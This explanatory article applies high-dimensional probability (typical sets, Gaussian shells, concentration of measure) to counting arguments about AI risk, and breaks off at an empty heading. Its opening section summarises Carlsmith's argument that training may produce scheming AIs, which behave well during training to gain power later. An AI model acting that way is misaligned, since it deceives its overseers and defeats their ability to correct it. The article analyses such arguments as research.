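# High-dimensional probability and the claim that most AI goals or weight settings are dangerous

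## What is claimed when most goals or most weight settings are called dangerous?

Several well-known arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are based on proportions. People who make them consider a large set of possibilities, such as every goal an AI system might have or every way of setting the numbers inside a neural network, and estimate what share would be bad for people. Some argue that nearly all of the possibilities are bad, so developers should expect a bad result. Others use the same kind of argument to reach the opposite conclusion. High-dimensional probability is the mathematics of such proportions when the possibilities differ in thousands or billions of ways at once.

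The best-known pessimistic version is about goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call caring about humans in the right way "a narrow target" in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an entry on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that very few of the ways of caring a little lead to a good future. For example, an AI could care a little about "free people getting what they want" and grant every wish within an energy budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. Or it could count all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

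A more specific argument concerns scheming, which means behaving well in training as a means to gain power later for other ends. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, points out that an AI might want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, and that any of these goals could give it a reason to scheme and so to score well in training. An AI that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If the training rewards gold coins, it has to want the coins, or something very closely correlated with getting them, or the reward itself. In this sense there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer. (Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, and the argument has critics.)

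The volume hypothesis, on the other side, is that among the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, those that also do well on new data fill a much larger volume than those that do badly (as stated in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). This is a claim about accuracy, though people sometimes take it to mean that most networks that fit the data are harmless. A network could do very well on new examples of a harmful task. To conclude that most of these networks are harmless, one also has to assume that the developers trained for something benign, and that doing well on new data includes not doing anything terrible in unfamiliar situations.

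### The form of the argument

These arguments share a skeleton. There is a space, meaning a set of possibilities. There is a measure, a rule that gives each region of the space a size. The arguer marks out a region, divides its size by the size of the whole, and gets a ratio. With $\mu$ for the measure, $S$ for the set of possibilities and $D$ for the dangerous part of it:

$$\text{dangerous share} = \frac{\mu(D)}{\mu(S)}$$

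The last step, unlike the earlier ones, uses the ratio to predict what the systems that developers actually train will be like. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes the inference this way: more of the possible networks have some property, so a trained network will probably have it. The ratio alone doesn't justify that conclusion, which also requires a premise about how training selects among the possible networks.

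$S$ varies from one argument to the next. In the "narrow target" argument, it contains a very broad range of preferences. Carlsmith restricts it to goals that earn high reward, to account for the selection that developers already know they will apply. In the volume hypothesis, it contains only weight settings with zero training error. A property can be vanishingly rare in the whole space and still hold for most of the part that survives training, or the other way round, so the share for one $S$ can't be substituted for the share for another.

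The size of a space also does not determine what fraction of its members have a given property. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges quotes a 2008 essay on "mind design space", which considers all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. Any claim that all minds have some property then has about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ chances to be false. That is a reason to think the space contains at least one strange mind. Gyges contrasts it with a later passage about a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" (a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them). The later passage involves a random draw, which requires a measure.

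### Goals and weights as points in a space

Goal space is the set of goals an agent might have, given a chosen way of describing goals. One simple description is a list of numbers, each recording how much the agent values one feature of the world, such as knowledge, novelty or human pleasure. With two features, each goal is a point on a sheet of paper, and with three it's a point in a room. The dimension of the space is how many numbers it takes to describe a goal. The same arithmetic works with a thousand dimensions, although nobody can draw a space like that.

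Dimension matters for the "narrow target" argument because, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, alignment (roughly, an AI wanting what its makers or humanity would want it to want) is not a single spectrum. They imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except the preference for novelty. If a goal is represented as a list of numbers, this one matches ours in every coordinate but one, yet the superintelligence makes the same "best" day repeat forever. They don't expect this outcome, but use it to show that being close in most dimensions may not be enough.

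A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many multiplications and additions using stored numbers called parameters, or weights. Parameter space, which is more concrete, is the set of all possible weight settings of a given network, with one dimension per weight. The smallest image classifier that Pakman and colleagues studied has 75,958 weights. Even with each weight limited to −1 or +1, there are $2^{75{,}958}$ possible networks, a number with 22,866 digits. Carlsmith assumes about a trillion weights in rough calculations for large language models.

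A weight setting is dangerous if the network behaves dangerously with those weights. Because many weight settings can produce the same behaviour, and several goals can too, "99% of goals are dangerous" and "99% of weight settings are dangerous" are different claims.

### Training, loss and generalisation

A training program sets the weights automatically, usually starting from random values. It runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the wanted ones. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where "stochastic" means each step uses a random handful of the examples. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, this process adjusts billions of weights in a modern system and repeats billions of times.

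A toy example shows how many weight settings can fit the same training data. A network with three weights predicts $y = ax^2 + bx + c$ and has two training examples: when $x$ is 1, $y$ should be 3, and when $x$ is 2, $y$ should be 5. The loss is the sum of the squared errors. With all three weights at zero, the loss is $9 + 25 = 34$. It is zero when $a = t$, $b = 2 - 3t$ and $c = 1 + 2t$, for any number $t$. The two examples impose two equations on three unknowns, so the perfect fits form a line through the three-dimensional parameter space. *How to think about overparameterized models* describes the general case, in which there are far more weights than data points and a fit is typically one point on a high-dimensional surface of fits.

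To generalise is to do well on inputs that were not in the training data. Suppose the true rule behind the examples is $y = 2x + 1$, so the right answer at $x = 10$ is 21. A perfect fit with a given $t$ predicts $21 + 72t$, which is correct when $t = 0$ but gives 93 when $t = 1$. The training loss is the same for both. Martinetz and Martinetz (2022), in *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?*, define a bad solution as one with zero training error but a true error above a chosen threshold.

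Similarly, different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, another entry on the book's website, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, for approving looks or for bright colours. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted during training, but they could lead to different behaviour later.

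### Volume, density, mass and prior

Volume is the most familiar measure. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, whether it has three dimensions or a thousand. When the possibilities are discrete, as with weights that can only be −1 or +1, the natural counterpart of volume is a count. A probability distribution is a measure whose total is 1.

A fixed parameter space has more than one reasonable measure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the size of the neighbourhood around a network in which behaviour stays similar, using either a uniform or a Gaussian measure. A uniform measure gives equal probability to equal volumes within some range. A Gaussian measure follows a bell curve in every dimension, so a region near the centre gets more probability than a region of the same volume far out. The same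 neighbourhood can have very different sizes under the two measures.

Probability density is probability per unit of volume at a point, while probability mass is the total probability of a region, found by adding up density over the region's volume. When probability is uneven, the places with the highest density may not hold the most mass, just as Monaco has a much higher population density than Russia but far fewer people. The region around a point of very high density can have hardly any mass because its volume is so small, and this is normal in high dimensions. The most probable goal, in the sense of highest density, can therefore differ from the sort of goal you would probably draw.

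A prior is the distribution over goals or weight settings that someone assumes before taking training into account. Carlsmith uses the word for a starting expectation that comes from counting the possibilities and that strong enough selection in training can overcome.

### A square and a 1,000-dimensional cube

People tend to draw these spaces as a shape with a blob inside. In the 2008 essay's drawing, Gyges notes, the minds humans might realistically create take up about half of the area, though they are an extremely small share of all possible minds. The drawing misleads partly because it is imprecise, and partly because volume in many dimensions doesn't behave like area.

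If a square with sides of length 1 has a margin 0.005 wide along every edge, the inner square has sides of 0.99 and an area of $0.99^2 = 0.9801$, so the margin holds about 2% of the area. In a 1,000-dimensional cube with the same side length and margin, the inner cube has a volume of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, and the margin holds 99.996% of the volume. A point chosen uniformly at random is in the inner cube only if all 1,000 of its coordinates are outside the margin, which is very unlikely even though each coordinate has a 99% chance of being outside it.

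Round targets fill an even smaller share of a high-dimensional space. A disc that touches all four sides of the square covers 79% of it, but the ball that touches every face of the 1,000-dimensional cube fills about $3 \times 10^{-1187}$ of its volume.

With enough coordinates, even a mild requirement will exclude almost all points if every coordinate must satisfy it and a uniform draw has a small chance of failing it in each one. How many points it excludes depends heavily on that chance. If the chance that a coordinate falls in the margin is 0.001% instead of 1%, the inner cube holds $0.99999^{1000}$ of the probability, or about 99%. A change of less than one percentage point per coordinate therefore raises the inner cube's share from almost none of the probability to almost all of it.

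### Share, measure and draw

Saying that most goals or most weight settings are dangerous means answering three questions: what share of the space is dangerous, which measure defines that share, and whether training draws from that measure. The three-weight example is small enough for us to answer them one at a time, using "inaccurate on new data" in place of "dangerous".

We can call a perfect fit good if its prediction at $x = 10$ is within 1 of the right answer, which requires $t$ to lie between $-1/72$ and $1/72$. If $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, 1.4% of the fits are good. If the prediction only has to be within 10 of the right answer, 14% are good. The share therefore depends on how accurate a good fit must be, as well as on the space of fits.

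We can instead keep the original boundary and change the measure. If $t$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 84% of the fits are good, even though each fit behaves the same as before.

Neither figure is a prediction of what training will produce. Gradient descent on this problem, started with all three weights at zero and taking small steps, always ends at $t = 2/7$, where the prediction at $x = 10$ is about 41.6, rather than at a random point on the line of fits. Random starting weights would make the results vary, but their distribution would depend on how the starting weights were distributed, not on how much of the line is good. For real networks, whether training results match the volumes has to be checked by experiment. Pakman and colleagues compare the test accuracy shared by the largest volume of perfect fits with the accuracy that SGD reaches.

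## Why does almost all the probability lie far from the most probable point?

A prior over goals or weight settings usually has a mode, or most probable point. When the prior covers thousands of independent numbers, practically no draw from it is near the mode, although draws from a distribution over one or two numbers are typically close to it. A biased coin is the easiest case to calculate, because it only takes counting.

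### A thousand tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. An outcome is the full sequence, in order. Heads is the more probable result at every toss, so the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row, with probability

$$0.9^{1000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-46}$$

Any one particular sequence with 900 heads and 100 tails has probability

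$$0.9^{900} \times 0.1^{100} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{-142}$$

Each switch from heads to tails divides the probability by 9, so 100 switches divide it by $9^{100}$, or about $10^{95}$. *AEP and Typicality* gives the probabilities as $2^{-152}$ for all heads and $2^{-469}$ for the mixed sequence.

All heads is therefore far more probable than any sequence that a real run is likely to produce. But it is only one sequence, and there are about $6.4 \times 10^{139}$ ways to place 100 tails among 1,000 tosses. Together those sequences have a probability of about 4.2%. Exactly 899 heads, or exactly 901, is nearly as likely, and the probability of getting from 870 to 930 heads is about 99.9%.

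Bob Carpenter simulated a similar case in a 2017 tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistics. He ran a million sets of 100 trials, each trial with an 80% chance of success. The most probable sequence is 100 successes, but the most successes in any set was 96.

### The typical set

The probability of a sequence is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, which is easier to handle. Each heads adds $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.152$ to a sequence's negative log-probability, and each tails adds $-\log_2 0.1 = 3.322$. (The unit is the bit.) The expected amount per toss is the coin's entropy, $H$:

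$$H = 0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The typical set contains the sequences whose own average per toss is close to $H$. For sequences of length $n$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$A_\varepsilon^{(n)} = \left\{ x : \left| -\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x) - H \right| \le \varepsilon \right\}$$

The asymptotic equipartition property (AEP) is the theorem that a long random sequence almost certainly belongs to this set, however small the tolerance:

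$$\Pr\left( X \in A_\varepsilon^{(n)} \right) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

The proof is short. Because the tosses are independent, the negative log-probability of a sequence is a sum of $n$ independent terms, all with mean $H$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$. By the law of large numbers, the average of such terms approaches their mean. For the speed of this, note that the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, then gives

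$$\Pr\left( X \notin A_\varepsilon^{(n)} \right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2}$$

For this coin, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.90. With 1,000 tosses and a tolerance of 0.09, the typical set consists of the sequences with 872 to 928 heads. The upper bound on the probability of falling outside this set is 11%, but the actual probability is about 0.3%.

The all-heads sequence averages 0.152 bits per toss, 0.317 below the entropy. That gap is the same for any number of tosses, so the typical set never includes the most probable sequence if the tolerance is under 0.317. In *The Source Coding Theorem* (2003), a chapter of his information theory textbook, David MacKay prints fifteen random strings of 100 symbols with the same 90/10 split. Their base-2 log-probabilities range from −65.9 to −37.3, around a mean of −46.9. The most probable string has a log-probability of −15.2.

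The definition also gives the size of the set. Every member has a probability of at least $2^{-n(H+\varepsilon)}$, and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most $2^{n(H+\varepsilon)}$ members. Every member also has a probability of at most $2^{-n(H-\varepsilon)}$, and together they hold nearly all the probability, so there can't be many fewer than $2^{n(H-\varepsilon)}$. The set therefore has roughly $2^{nH}$ members, or $2^{469}$ for the coin.

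The approximation is loose, since a tolerance of 0.09 gives bounds of about $2^{379}$ and $2^{559}$. But even the upper bound is only about one in $2^{441}$ of all $2^{1000}$ sequences, so a fair coin would practically never produce a sequence from the biased coin's typical set. The fair coin has no single most probable sequence, because each one has probability $2^{-1000}$, and all of them are typical.

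MacKay warns in *The Source Coding Theorem* that typical sequences are not all about equally probable, despite what the word "equipartition" suggests. The number of tails in 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of about 9.5, and each extra tail lowers the log-probability by 3.17 bits, so the log-probability varies by about 30 bits. Two ordinary runs can therefore differ in probability by a factor of $2^{30}$, roughly a billion. This spread grows with the square root of the number of tosses, $n$, while the total log-probability grows in proportion to $n$, so only the log-probability per toss approaches a constant.

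### The smallest set with nearly all the probability

The mode's absence from the typical set does not show that the mode is improbable. The set's definition excludes sequences that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable, and one could choose a different set.

*Lossy Compression* describes an alternative, the smallest set with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. One builds it by discarding outcomes, the least probable first, until discarding another would bring the total probability lost above $\delta$. For the coin with $\delta = 0.01$, the set contains the sequences with at most about 122 tails. It includes the mode, all heads, because that would be the last outcome discarded.

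The smallest set includes the mode and the typical set does not, but the two sets cover nearly the same probability mass. Sequences with more than 928 heads belong to the smallest set but not to the typical set, and their total probability is about 0.1%. In an exercise in his Stan tutorial, Carpenter asks readers to show that the probability of the difference between the two kinds of set quickly goes to zero.

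MacKay proves that a much smaller set of sequences can't hold most of the probability, even if it contains the most probable ones. In any set of $2^{n(H-2\varepsilon)}$ sequences, the typical ones each have probability at most $2^{-n(H-\varepsilon)}$, so together they have at most $2^{-n\varepsilon}$. The rest together have at most the probability that lies outside the typical set. In the coin example, even the $2^{289}$ most probable sequences, including all heads, hold at most about 0.3% of the probability.

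### Where the volume of a ball is

For continuous quantities such as weights, volume replaces the count of sequences. If you shrink the radius of an $n$-dimensional ball by 1%, you multiply its volume by $0.99^n$. The outer 1% of the radius therefore holds this share of the volume:

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

*Gaussian measures in high dimension* (2018) gives the share as 10% in 10 dimensions, 39% in 50 and 63% in 100. In 1,000 dimensions it is 99.996%, the same as for the cube's margin.

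A uniform distribution over the ball has the same density everywhere, so it has no single most probable point. A distribution that peaks at the centre is a better test, because its density falls with distance from the centre while the volume of a thin shell at that distance grows.

### The Gaussian shell

A Gaussian in $n$ dimensions is called standard when its coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a distance $r$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so the mode is the centre. A shell of fixed small thickness at distance $r$ has a volume proportional to $r^{n-1}$. Multiplying the two gives the density of the distance itself:

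$$f(r) \propto r^{n-1} e^{-r^2/2}$$

The first factor rises very steeply with $r$ and the second eventually falls faster. To find the peak, take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

$$\frac{n-1}{r} - r = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad r = \sqrt{n-1}$$

The second derivative of $\log f$ at that point is −2. The same is true of a bell curve with variance 1/2 at its peak, so near its own peak $f$ looks like a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The distance from the centre is therefore close to $\sqrt{n}$, give or take 0.7, and this spread doesn't grow with the dimension. *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* shows that, for any $\beta$ up to $\sqrt{n}$, at most $3e^{-c\beta^2}$ of the mass lies at a distance from the centre that differs from $\sqrt{n}$ by more than $\beta$, where $c$ is a fixed positive constant.

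The law of large numbers gives the same result without calculus. The squared distance $r^2$ is a sum of $n$ independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it is about $n$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$. The log-density is a constant minus $r^2/2$, so the Gaussian's typical set, the points whose log-density is close to the average, is the thin shell of points at a distance close to $\sqrt{n}$.

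With $n = 10{,}000$, the squared distance from the centre is 10,000 give or take 141, and the distance is 100 give or take 0.7. About 99.7% of draws land between 97.9 and 102.1 from the centre. The density at the centre is $e^{5000}$ (about $10^{2171}$) times the density on the shell. Even so, the probability of a draw within 90 of the centre is below $10^{-46}$, which is less than the probability of 1,000 heads in a row from the biased coin.

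| Dimensions | Median distance from the mode | Probability of a draw within 1 of the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 68% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 39% |
| 10 | 3.06 | 0.017% |
| 100 | 9.97 | about $2 \times 10^{-80}$ |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | about $10^{-17831}$ |

The individual coordinates of a draw are ordinary. In 10,000 dimensions, around 6,800 coordinates lie within 1 of zero, as expected from a bell curve. A draw close to the mode would need nearly all 10,000 to be tiny at once. In the Stan tutorial, Carpenter makes the same point about people: somebody who is average in every respect is an outlier, because it's rare to have so many features that close to average.

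The shell also forms when the coordinates don't follow an exact bell curve. *Thin shell phenomenon* (2025) states a theorem from Roman Vershynin's textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* that covers any independent coordinates with a mean square of 1 and tails that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The distance from zero again stays within a roughly constant amount of $\sqrt{n}$, and that amount depends on the tails, not on $n$. Weights limited to −1 and +1, like those in the networks of Pakman and colleagues, are an extreme case because every setting lies at exactly the same distance from zero. For their smallest classifier, that distance is $\sqrt{75{,}958} \approx 275.6$.

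### The peak moves when the coordinates change

The formula for $f(r)$ describes the same Gaussian as before, but it peaks on the shell, while the density in the original coordinates peaks at the centre. Both peaks are correct because the two densities use different units. The original density is probability per unit of $n$-dimensional volume, while $f(r)$ is probability per unit of radius. A small step in radius covers much more volume far from the centre than near it.

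The coin example is a discrete version of this. The most probable sequence is all heads, but the most probable *number* of heads is 900. Grouping the sequences by their number of heads changes which outcome is most probable, although renaming them would not, since their probabilities would stay the same.

For continuous quantities the mode can move even when no grouping takes place. If $y$ is a smooth relabelling of $x$, with one value of $y$ for each value of $x$, then

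$$p_Y(y) = p_X(x) \left| \frac{dx}{dy} \right|$$

and the stretching factor on the right can shift the peak. Suppose a goal includes a positive number $w$ for how much an agent cares about novelty, and a prior makes $\ln w$ follow a standard bell curve. The density of $\ln w$ peaks at 0, which means $w = 1$. The density of $w$ itself peaks at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If the goal consists of 1,000 such numbers, all independent, the "most probable goal" has every number equal to 1 in the first description and every number equal to 0.37 in the second. Nothing about the agent or the prior has changed.

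The probability mass of a region doesn't depend on the coordinates. The probability that $w$ lies between 0.5 and 2 is 51% whether we use $w$ or its logarithm. In the continuous case, the typical set can shift with the coordinates, as the mode does, because its definition uses density. But 99.7% of the draws still land between the same two distances from the centre, whatever coordinates we use to describe that region.

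Changing coordinates is guaranteed to preserve the share of goals with some property only if the distribution stays fixed, and a prior that is uniform in $\ln w$ is a different distribution from one that is uniform in $w$. So a claim about the most probable goal depends on both the prior and the coordinates, whereas a claim about the share of goals with some property depends only on the prior.

### An empty translation

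Translation software of the late 2010s is a practical example. A neural translation model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of words in the target language by multiplying the probabilities of successive words or pieces of words. There are far too many sequences to check them all, so developers used beam search, a shortcut that builds a translation from left to right and keeps only the best few partial versions at each step.

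Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to compute the true mode, the most probable translation of a sentence. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their search could safely discard any partial translation less probable than the best complete one already found. They tested it on 2,169 sentences, translating from English to German. For 51.8% of them, the mode was a translation with no words. Beam search with ten partial translations missed the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and missing it made the translations much better. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, while the exact search scored 2.1.

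Some invented numbers show how a model can prefer an empty output and still almost never produce one in a random draw. Say the empty translation has a probability of 0.1%, and a good 20-word translation has an average probability of one half per word. The good translation then has a probability of $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, which makes the empty one roughly a thousand times more probable. If the other 99.9% is spread over a huge number of reasonable translations, only one random draw in a thousand comes out empty. (Stahlberg and Byrne compared search methods, not random draws, so their results don't give the real figure.)

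The coin analogy is imperfect because all heads is the correct mode for the coin, whereas Stahlberg and Byrne blame the empty translations on a fault in the models, a bias towards short outputs. In a larger model, the empty translation was the most probable one for only 25.8% of the sentences. When they restricted the exact search to translations as long as the human one, it scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, slightly above beam search's 37.0, so the most probable translation of the right length was a good one. The problem of empty translations was common enough that *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) still treated it as a known feature of translation models two years later.

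### When the most probable point is a good guide

In *Concentration of measure and typical sets*, a thread on Stan's user forum, one contributor calls the neighbourhood of the mode "a terrible characterization of a distribution in high dimensions". This seems right as a rule of thumb, but there are exceptions, and some could matter for priors over goals and weights.

Low-dimensional distributions are the simplest exception. In one dimension, 68% of a Gaussian's mass lies within one standard deviation of the mode, so the mode is a sensible guess for the value of a random draw.

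The most probable point can also hold most of the probability if the peak is very sharp. If a coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, 1,000 tosses come out all heads with a probability of 99%. All heads holds most of the probability as long as the expected number of tails, here 0.01, is well below 1. But a peak that is sharp enough for a thousand dimensions may be much too blunt for a million. The same coin tossed a million times should give about 10 tails, and the probability of all heads drops to about 0.0045%.

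A continuous distribution is sharp only relative to some distance that matters. A Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate still puts almost all its mass in a thin shell, but the shell is only about 0.1 from the centre. Suppose this is a distribution over weight settings, and the network behaves the same way everywhere within 0.2 of the mode. Then the mode is an excellent guide to how a random draw will behave, even though practically no draw comes closer to it than about 0.098. If behaviour changes completely within a distance of 0.05, the mode may be no guide at all.

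Finally, the calculations for the coin and the Gaussian assumed independence. Suppose we draw a point in 10,000 dimensions by picking its distance from the centre from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, ignoring the sign, and then picking a direction at random. The average squared distance is 10,000, the same as for the standard Gaussian. But about 8% of these points land within 10 of the centre, where the Gaussian has almost no probability, and there is no thin shell. A prior over goals would behave more like this if one shared factor made all of an agent's preferences strong or weak together.

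## Why do random draws come out nearly all alike, and what decides which way?

Distance from the centre hardly varies between draws from a high-dimensional Gaussian, and the same is true of many other quantities. If a score depends only a little on each of many independent numbers, almost every draw gets nearly the same score, which is called concentration of measure. This makes claims about "almost all" goals or weight settings easy to establish. It also makes them easy to reverse, because a small change in the distribution can move nearly every draw's score across a threshold.

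### The concentration inequality

The condition on the score is a limit on its steepness. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if moving a distance $d$, in any direction, changes its value by at most $Ld$:

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

$L$ is the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance moved, like the steepest slope on a hillside. The distance from the centre has $L = 1$, because moving a distance $d$ changes it by at most $d$. For the mean of $n$ coordinates, raising every coordinate by $\delta$ raises the mean by $\delta$ and is a move of length $\delta\sqrt{n}$. No other move of that length raises the mean by more, so the mean has $L = 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 coordinates.

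Suppose $x$ is a draw from a standard Gaussian. If $\mathbb{E}f$ is the average score, then for any $t > 0$

$$\Pr\left(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2L^2}\right)$$

Guédon and Prochno (2024) state the inequality for $L = 1$ in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, and dividing $f$ by $L$ gives the general form. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension $n$, so a score with $L = 1$ lies within 3.3 of its average in at least 99% of draws, whether there are ten coordinates or ten billion.

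This result is strong because the draws themselves are far apart. Two independent draws in $n$ dimensions are typically about $\sqrt{2n}$ from each other, which is 141 when $n = 10{,}000$. The Lipschitz condition with $L = 1$ therefore allows a score to differ by 141 between them. Yet for 98% of pairs it differs by at most 6, according to Tel Aviv University's lecture notes *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (2005).

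The idea goes back to Paul Lévy, who showed that among regions of a given area on a sphere, a round cap gains the least area when its boundary moves outwards by a fixed distance. Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, uses this result to derive the concentration of Lipschitz functions on the sphere. *Hypercontractivity and Lower Deviation Estimates in Normed Spaces* (2019) recounts that Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson (1974) and Christer Borell (1975) independently solved the corresponding problem for the Gaussian. In the same decade Vitali Milman turned concentration into a general principle. Michel Talagrand later extended it to many other kinds of independent variables, which contributed to his 2024 Abel Prize. Raginsky and Sason (2012), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding*, quote his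 informal summary that a quantity that depends smoothly on many independent variables, but not too much on any one of them, is "essentially constant".

The coordinates need not be Gaussian. McDiarmid's inequality, which Raginsky and Sason also cover, applies to independent coordinates of any kind, as long as changing coordinate $i$ alone can't change $f$ by more than some amount $c_i$:

$$\Pr\left(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\right)$$

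If a goal consists of 10,000 independent yes/no features and the score is the share of yeses, every $c_i$ is 0.0001. Fewer than one goal in 100,000 then scores more than 0.025 away from the average.

### Why the dimension drops out

The Tel Aviv University notes include a short proof of a weaker version, which explains where the dimension goes. Take two independent draws, $x$ and $y$, and follow the score along a path from one to the other. A straight line is a bad choice. If both draws are about 100 from the centre, the midpoint of the line is only about 71 from it, in a region where practically no draws fall. An arc stays among the draws:

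$$z(\alpha) = x\cos\alpha + y\sin\alpha, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le \pi/2$$

Since $\cos^2\alpha + \sin^2\alpha = 1$, each coordinate of $z$ still has variance 1, so every point on the arc is a draw from the same Gaussian. The velocity along the arc, $v = -x\sin\alpha + y\cos\alpha$, is another draw from that Gaussian, independent of $z$.

The score changes at a rate equal to the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of $f$ at $z$. The gradient is at most $L$ long and $v$ is about $\sqrt{n}$ long, so the rate could be as high as $L\sqrt{n}$ if the two pointed the same way. But $v$ is independent of the gradient, and a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. (Abel Prize's *Concentration of measure* (2024) puts this geometrically: nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies in a small belt around the equator.) The dot product of $v$ with a fixed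 vector of length $L$ follows a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation $L$, for any $n$. Its average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,L$, and $\alpha$ runs over an interval of length $\pi/2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(y)| \le \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,L \approx 1.25\,L$$

When the score is the mean of the coordinates, the true average difference is $1.13L$, so the argument gives away very little.

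The exponential bound takes more work. Raginsky and Sason describe a route through an inequality of Leonard Gross and an argument that Gross credited to Ira Herbst. For a score with $L = 1$, these give

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(f - \mathbb{E}f)} \le e^{\lambda^2/2}$$

for every $\lambda > 0$. A draw whose score exceeds the average by $t$ or more contributes at least $e^{\lambda t}$ to the expectation on the left, so the probability of such draws is at most $e^{\lambda^2/2 - \lambda t}$. Setting $\lambda = t$ makes this $e^{-t^2/2}$. The same bound holds for scores that fall short by $t$, hence the factor of 2.

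### Almost all or almost none

We call a draw dangerous if its score is above some threshold. If the average score is below the threshold by $t$, at most a share $e^{-t^2/2L^2}$ of the draws are dangerous. If the average is above the threshold by $t$, at most that same share are not dangerous. The dangerous share can be far from both 0 and 1 only when the average is within a few multiples of $L$ of the threshold.

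For example, suppose a goal is a list of 10,000 independent numbers, each measuring how much the goal conflicts with human interests in one respect. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A goal's score is the average of its numbers, and the goal is dangerous if its score is above 0.025. If the curve is centered on 0, scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and about 0.6% of goals are dangerous. If the curve is centered on 0.05 instead, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean and about 99.4% of goals are dangerous.

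| Coordinates | Standard deviation of the score | Dangerous share, coordinate mean 0 | Dangerous share, coordinate mean 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | about $3 \times 10^{-138}$ | all but about $3 \times 10^{-138}$ |

A shift of 0.05 hardly matters with one coordinate, but with a million it determines whether essentially no goals are dangerous or essentially none are benign.

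The more coordinates there are, the more precisely someone would have to choose the coordinate mean to get a mixed answer. For 10,000 coordinates, the dangerous share is between 1% and 99% when the mean is between about 0.002 and 0.048. For a million, the mean must be between 0.0227 and 0.0273. For a trillion independent coordinates, the number of weights Carlsmith assumes in a large language model, the range is about 0.000005 wide.

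Physicists see similar effects in phase transitions. The Abel Prize citation by the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters (2024) mentions Talagrand's results on such sharp thresholds.

High dimension can explain why the dangerous share would be extreme, but in this example it doesn't explain why the share would be 99.4% rather than 0.6%. That depends on which side of the threshold the average falls, and the average depends on the assumed distribution and the chosen score. Anyone who says that almost all goals are dangerous because goal space is huge still has to argue that the average falls on the dangerous side.

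For some scores, though, the number of dimensions affects which way the draws come out. Suppose a single bad coordinate is enough to make a goal dangerous, which is closer to the "narrow target" argument. The score is then the lowest coordinate, which also has $L = 1$. With 10,000 coordinates of mean 0, the lowest is usually around −3.8. If a goal is dangerous when any coordinate is below −3, about 99.9999% of goals are dangerous. If the limit is −5, only 0.3% are, but with the same limit the share rises to 25% for a million coordinates and practically 100% for a hundred million. This happens because adding coordinates lowers the expected minimum, even though it doesn't change the expected mean.

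### Similar distributions that hardly overlap

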